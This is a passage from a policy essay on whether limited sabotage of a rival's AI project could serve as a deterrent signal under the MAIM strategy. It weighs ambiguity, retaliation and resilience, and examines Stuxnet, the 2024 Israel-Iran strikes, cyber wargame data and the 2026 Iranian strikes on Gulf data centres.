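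Signalling may also take too long. MIRI and Arnold both worry that a recursion could move too fast for rivals to identify it and respond. Even if it took months or longer, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, signalling would take longer than disruption. The attacker has to strike, wait while the victim works out what happened and debates its response, and then judge that response before deciding whether to strike again. A few months might allow for several sabotage operations but only one or two such exchanges.

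### Ambiguity as a deterrent

Hendrycks and Khoja defend vague red lines by comparing them to legal standards such as "reasonable", which constrain behaviour without precise definitions. They think tax law, which mostly avoids such terms, is unusually fragile. Delaney notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew its incursions would always go unpunished.

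These examples are persuasive evidence that ambiguity can help a threat, but after an attack it is a handicap. The victim has to decide what to stop doing, and a vague red line gives it little guidance. A Russian pilot who loses an aircraft over NATO territory can at least infer that flying there was the problem. The owner of a damaged data centre may have been doing many things at once, with no clear way to tell which of them provoked the attack.

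The attacker can clear up much of this ambiguity by explaining itself, if the two governments are talking. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Such a channel could make an attack easier to interpret. It would also let a government state its objection without an attack, so an attack would show only that the government was serious.

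Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, is much less confident that governments could manage the ambiguity. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no obvious point at which to attack. He repeats the warning he made with his colleagues that rivals would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A victim that suspicious would be more likely to mistake a small warning for the start of a general attack.

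### Retaliation

The prospective attacker may also be too afraid of retaliation to send the signal. Wildeford and Delaney consider this the biggest problem for MAIM's credibility. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they read as saying that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

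But danger also gives a signal its value, so the attacker cannot simply choose an attack too small to provoke retaliation. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, is certain that attacks below some level have little or no potential to trigger a nuclear response, but he doubts that either side would know in advance where that level is. A government trying to send a signal would therefore have to aim just above that level without knowing where it is.

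The victim could make limited sabotage even less likely to work as a signal by committing in advance to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation against any maiming attack, harden its AI projects and conceal their progress. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. An American president who had publicly made that promise would find it awkward to treat a limited attack as an invitation to negotiate, even if the message was clear.

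### Resilience and the Rideout strategy

A government may instead try to make sabotage matter less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities, to deter conflict and protect American progress from disruption. Under this strategy, the United States would neither try to win the race nor limit its pace. They draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

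Mazarr makes a related proposal, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also disperse, defend and harden their facilities, build in spare capacity and preserve the ability to retaliate. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

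Resilience would weaken a signal by making the later attacks less frightening. Reducing the damage from the first attack would not be enough by itself, since Kahn's explosion in an empty desert also does almost no damage. In the worked example, suppose that a resolved rival could no longer stop the project but only delay it, so that racing on under attack was worth 20 to the government instead of −150. Halting is worth 0, so the government would race on even if it were certain of its rival's resolve. To change the government's mind, the rival would have to threaten something other than the project, which would bring both sides closer to a general war.

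No country has this kind of protection yet. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier AI depends on fragile supply chains and on huge data centres that give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Protecting all of this would take a long time and make a country less competitive. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller concedes that states pay most of the cost of protection in advance, and that an attacker can target whatever they leave unprotected. He also expects private companies to resist sacrificing efficiency unless they are convinced of the danger. But he thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively.

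The two camps also disagree about how a rival would interpret protection. Hendrycks and Khoja see hardening in defiance of warnings as a sign of hostility. Mueller thinks most protective measures add little offensive power and so need not alarm anyone, though he admits that a country cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that might reassure its rivals. If the United States dispersed its data centres after a small Chinese attack, Beijing would struggle to tell whether Washington had understood and rejected the warning or had only repaired a weakness.

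## What past strikes and cyber operations show

Governments have often had to work out what a limited attack meant, so past cases can settle some of this dispute. Defenders of the signalling argument need cases in which the target recognised a strike as limited, understood the objection behind it and backed down. Critics can point to targets that misread a strike and to others that understood it but carried on.

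### Limited strikes on a homeland

Powell (1989), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, built a mathematical model of something close to Kahn's reciprocal reprisals. In the model, two states with incomplete information about each other bargain in turns. A state can inflict limited damage to make its threat of further punishment more credible.

Powell found that states in this position prefer smaller, less destructive attacks, but that having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely. An example much simpler than Powell's model, with invented numbers, suggests one reason. Suppose winning a dispute is worth 100 to a state. A large strike has a 30 per cent chance of making the opponent yield, and otherwise brings a reprisal that costs 50. Its expected value is 30 − 35, or −5, so the state holds back. A small strike has only a 20 per cent chance of success,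 but the reprisal costs 20. Its expected value is 20 − 16, or 4, so the state attacks.

In the model, uncertainty may also significantly strengthen deterrence, which gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of vague red lines in MAIM. States in the model also want to be able to strike enemy forces even when this can't limit the total damage the enemy could inflict. A target therefore can't assume that an attack on its forces is an attempt to disarm it, and the owner of a damaged data centre would face similar uncertainty about the attacker's aim.

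Israel and Iran traded limited strikes on each other's territory in 2024. On 1 April an air strike on an Iranian consular building in Damascus killed several commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Iran blamed Israel and promised to respond.

| Date in 2024 | Attack | Damage | Attacker's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–14 April | Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel | Light damage to an air base; one child badly injured | Iran announced the attack and called the matter concluded |
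| 19 April | Israel struck a military site near Isfahan | Damage to an air-defence radar | Israel did not officially claim the attack |
| 1 October | Iran fired at least 180 ballistic missiles at Israel | Hits on air bases; one Palestinian killed in the West Bank | Iran called it revenge for Israel's killing of its allies and a commander |
| 26 October | Israel struck air defences and missile factories | At least four Iranian soldiers killed | Israel acknowledged the attack at once |

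In April each side seems to have understood that the other wanted to stop. Iran's mission to the United Nations declared the matter closed while the attack was still under way, and warned of a more severe response if Israel made "another mistake". Israel waited five days and then hit a single radar in a part of Iran with important nuclear facilities. Iranian officials played down the strike, and the foreign minister compared the drones used in it to toys. Israel's silence made that easier, because Iran did not have to answer a public boast.

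The purpose of Iran's first attack is harder to determine. Israel's military said that it and its partners had intercepted 99 per cent of the weapons. Iran may have counted on that, or it may have hoped to do much more damage and failed. Kahn's explosion in an empty desert is designed to do almost no harm, whereas Iran's attack did little harm largely because of Israel's defences. If more missiles had got through, Israel might have responded on a much larger scale, even though Iran's intentions would have been the same.

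The April strikes also failed to change either side's policy for long. Israel went on killing Iranian commanders and allies, Iran attacked again within six months, and both October attacks did more damage than those in April. In June 2025 Israel began a twelve-day air campaign against Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership, and the United States joined it. Another joint campaign followed in 2026. Other events contributed to these later wars, including the collapse of much of Hezbollah's power in Lebanon, so the wars don't prove that the earlier signals were useless. But the two rounds of restrained strikes did not establish a lasting limit.

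The most successful limited strike of the period was Iran's missile attack on an American air base in Qatar near the end of the 2025 war. It answered the American bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites without prolonging the war. The attack killed nobody, and President Trump thanked Iran for giving early notice, did not retaliate and announced a ceasefire within hours. Under MAIM, a limited strike would have to achieve more, because the target would have to give up a project it valued, while the United States in 2025 only had to forgo another round of bombing.

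These cases involve very unequal opponents. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons and Iran has none, so neither side faced the mutual destruction that Kahn took for granted. Israel also had unusually good missile defences and an American ally urging restraint. China and the United States would have more to fear from a misunderstanding, which might make them more careful, but they have less experience interpreting each other's attacks.

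### Covert and cyber attacks

Israel's unclaimed strike near Isfahan shows that an attack can be deniable in public and obvious to its target. Austin Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017) that governments can use covert action to send messages that their rivals understand and believe. A rival's intelligence service may see what the public does not. The rival also has some reason to take the message seriously, because the government behind the operation spent resources on it and risked escalation.

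Carson and Yarhi-Milo draw on the Cold War, when the superpowers secretly supported opposite sides in other countries' wars. This support could last for years, and the rival superpower could watch it grow. Sabotage of an AI project might instead be a single intrusion that the attacker hopes the victim will mistake for a fault. Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument therefore applies best to a sustained campaign that the victim can recognise, even if both governments keep it from the public.

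*Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) offers some evidence on how people respond to cyber threats. It reports data from 1,090 players in 394 games of Tantalus, a wargame. Each player chose an action, then received any threats from the other players, and could change the action if a threat was relevant to it. The researchers could therefore see when a threat stopped a planned attack, which is almost impossible to observe in real life.

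Threats of cyber attack were less effective than nuclear threats at making players change their plans. Threatening to hack an AI project may therefore be a weak way to stop it, although a threat can be less effective than a nuclear one and still work. Booth and Reddie attribute the difference to how players perceived the two kinds of threat, not to doubts about whether the threatener could carry them out. If they are right, a successful intrusion might not make the threat much more effective, because it would mainly prove a capability the victim already believed in.

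Players who were planning a cyber attack were just as likely to back down under threat as players planning a conventional one. This also counts against MAIM, because if the leader in an AI race can deter sabotage by threatening to punish it, its rival may never send the signal. But the players seldom made such threats. They made far fewer when they faced a possible cyber operation than when they faced a physical attack, and seemed to accept intrusions as inevitable. Players in the tabletop exercises that MIRI described had much the same attitude to sabotage.

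Tantalus tested threats, so its results don't show how much a small cyber attack would have added to them. Booth and Reddie also acknowledge that players may not behave as real policymakers would. They list several reasons why cyber operations make poor signals outside the game. A state that finds an intruder in its networks may not know whether the intruder is spying, preparing for a later attack, trying to coerce it or about to attack. Revealing a cyber weapon, unlike testing a missile, also gives the target a chance to repair the weakness the weapon exploits.

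Data from real wars are no more encouraging. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of cyber attacks and physical violence in Ukraine and Syria and found that the cyber attacks had little or no effect on the fighting. Soldiers already under fire may have had little reason to care about a disrupted website, and a government whose most valuable research project was failing would probably react more strongly. Still, advocates of coercion by cyber attack can cite few successes.

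Cyber attacks may also become less informative as they become more common. *Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects cyber coercion to accelerate as hackers adopt AI agents. If agents make hacking cheaper, more attacks would resemble the cheap one in the earlier worked example, which barely changed the government's estimate.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the obvious precedent for MAIM's covert level. This malicious software damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Two years later, David Sanger of The New York Times reported, citing officials involved, that the United States and Israel had created it together. Neither government has formally accepted responsibility.

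The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. American officials told Sanger that the wider effort had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Some experts doubted this, pointing out that enrichment had steadily recovered.

While the operation went to plan, Iran could not have taken it as a warning. Sanger's sources said the attackers wanted Iranian engineers to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. In November 2010, after the discovery, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems in a limited number of centrifuges. By then Iran knew that somebody was willing to sabotage Natanz, and it had a good idea who.

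Iran did not change course after Stuxnet. By late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before, and had begun enriching uranium at a second plant, under a mountain at Fordow. It accepted limits on the programme in an interim deal that year and a fuller agreement in 2015, but only after years of negotiations and severe sanctions. Nothing here suggests that Stuxnet persuaded Iran to give way, though any delay it caused may have left more time for diplomacy.

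Stuxnet is an unfair test of signalling in one respect, because its makers were trying not to send a signal. A state following Hendrycks and Khoja's advice would pair its sabotage with demands and warnings. But secrecy also let the operation continue for so long, so an attacker may have to choose between delaying a project and communicating with its owner.

Even after the sabotage was exposed, Iran could have concluded either that the attackers were determined, because they had been willing to damage a closely guarded nuclear plant, or that they were reluctant to fight, because they had chosen a hidden tool over an air strike. Sanger reported that one American aim was to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran, so the clearest message may have gone to an ally.

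### Attacks on data centres

Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at a single plant without leading to open war. It is less certain that physical attacks on AI infrastructure would stay as limited. No nuclear power is known to have attacked another's AI project, but Iran has attacked data centres belonging to an American company.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. Amazon confirmed the damage the next day (Fortune, 2026). The strikes disrupted banks, payment services and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

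The strikes had several features of an exemplary attack. RUSI judges it highly likely that Iran chose the targets deliberately, and highly unlikely that it knew whether American or Israeli forces used them. Iran could not have been confident of weakening either military, so RUSI concludes that the attacks served mostly as a message to everyone who supported American military power. They also threatened the Gulf states' reputation as safe places to invest and made ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

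That is a broad audience and a vague demand. The IRGC also said it wanted to find out what part the facilities played in supporting enemy forces. An Emirati official, an Amazon executive and an American general could each have reached a different view of what Iran wanted them to stop doing. Iran's later threat against the Stargate AI campus in Abu Dhabi made it much clearer to the United States which act Iran was trying to prevent. According to Small Wars Journal, an Iranian spokesman said Iran would strike the campus if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities.

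Both the attacks and the threats expanded beyond their initial scope. On 11 March, a strike hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the IRGC and the Iranian army. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that the strike disrupted military pay, and that on the same day an IRGC-affiliated outlet published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. At the end of the month, the IRGC threatened 18 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, according to Capacity's *Iran’s IRGC lists US tech firms as ‘potential targets’* (2026). In July, it claimed to have hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

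The damage also grew after March, when CSIS described it as moderate. In April, disruption at a second group of Amazon facilities took the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what the company's backup design could withstand. Most customers had already moved elsewhere. An attacker who wants to send a measured warning has little control over consequences like these, which may become clear only months later.

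Iran does not seem to have got what it wanted from the Gulf's AI industry. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the March strikes were meant to create hesitation about the UAE's AI plans but failed. He wrote in May, before Amazon disclosed the permanent losses. By September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) was describing the continued outages as a test of the region's ambitions. Amazon still promised to replace its damaged UAE infrastructure and said it remained committed to Bahrain, so the attacks made business in the Gulf more expensive but did not drive the company out.

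This experience supports the critics less than it first appears to. Iran's drones hit Amazon's buildings after the war had begun, in retaliation for a joint American and Israeli campaign. The list of targets may have grown only because of the war. Iran was also not competing with the United States to build advanced AI, and it attacked commercial facilities in third countries, which is a less serious step than striking the American homeland.

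The United States might respond more harshly to a similar attack in future. CSIS recommends that it treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country itself, and meet the first test of that policy with "decisive force". CSIS also recommends keeping the list of protected companies vague. If Washington adopted such a policy, a rival planning a small strike on a data centre would have to expect a large response. The strike would then be stronger evidence of resolve but much more dangerous, the same trade-off that Kahn saw in nuclear demonstrations.

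Exercises about AI rivalry give another reason to expect strong reactions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND games about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks. Participants who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Officials would also use those procedures to debate what a limited attack meant. Leaders who believe in a first-mover advantage are the most likely to sabotage an AI project, or to defend one at any cost, so MAIM would probably be put into practice when both governments were least patient.

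Beliefs about shared dangers could instead encourage restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to study the race and finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. A government that already feared its own project might welcome a reason to stop. Iran did not fear its centrifuges in this way, nor did Amazon fear its data centres, so neither case tests how such a government would respond to a limited attack.
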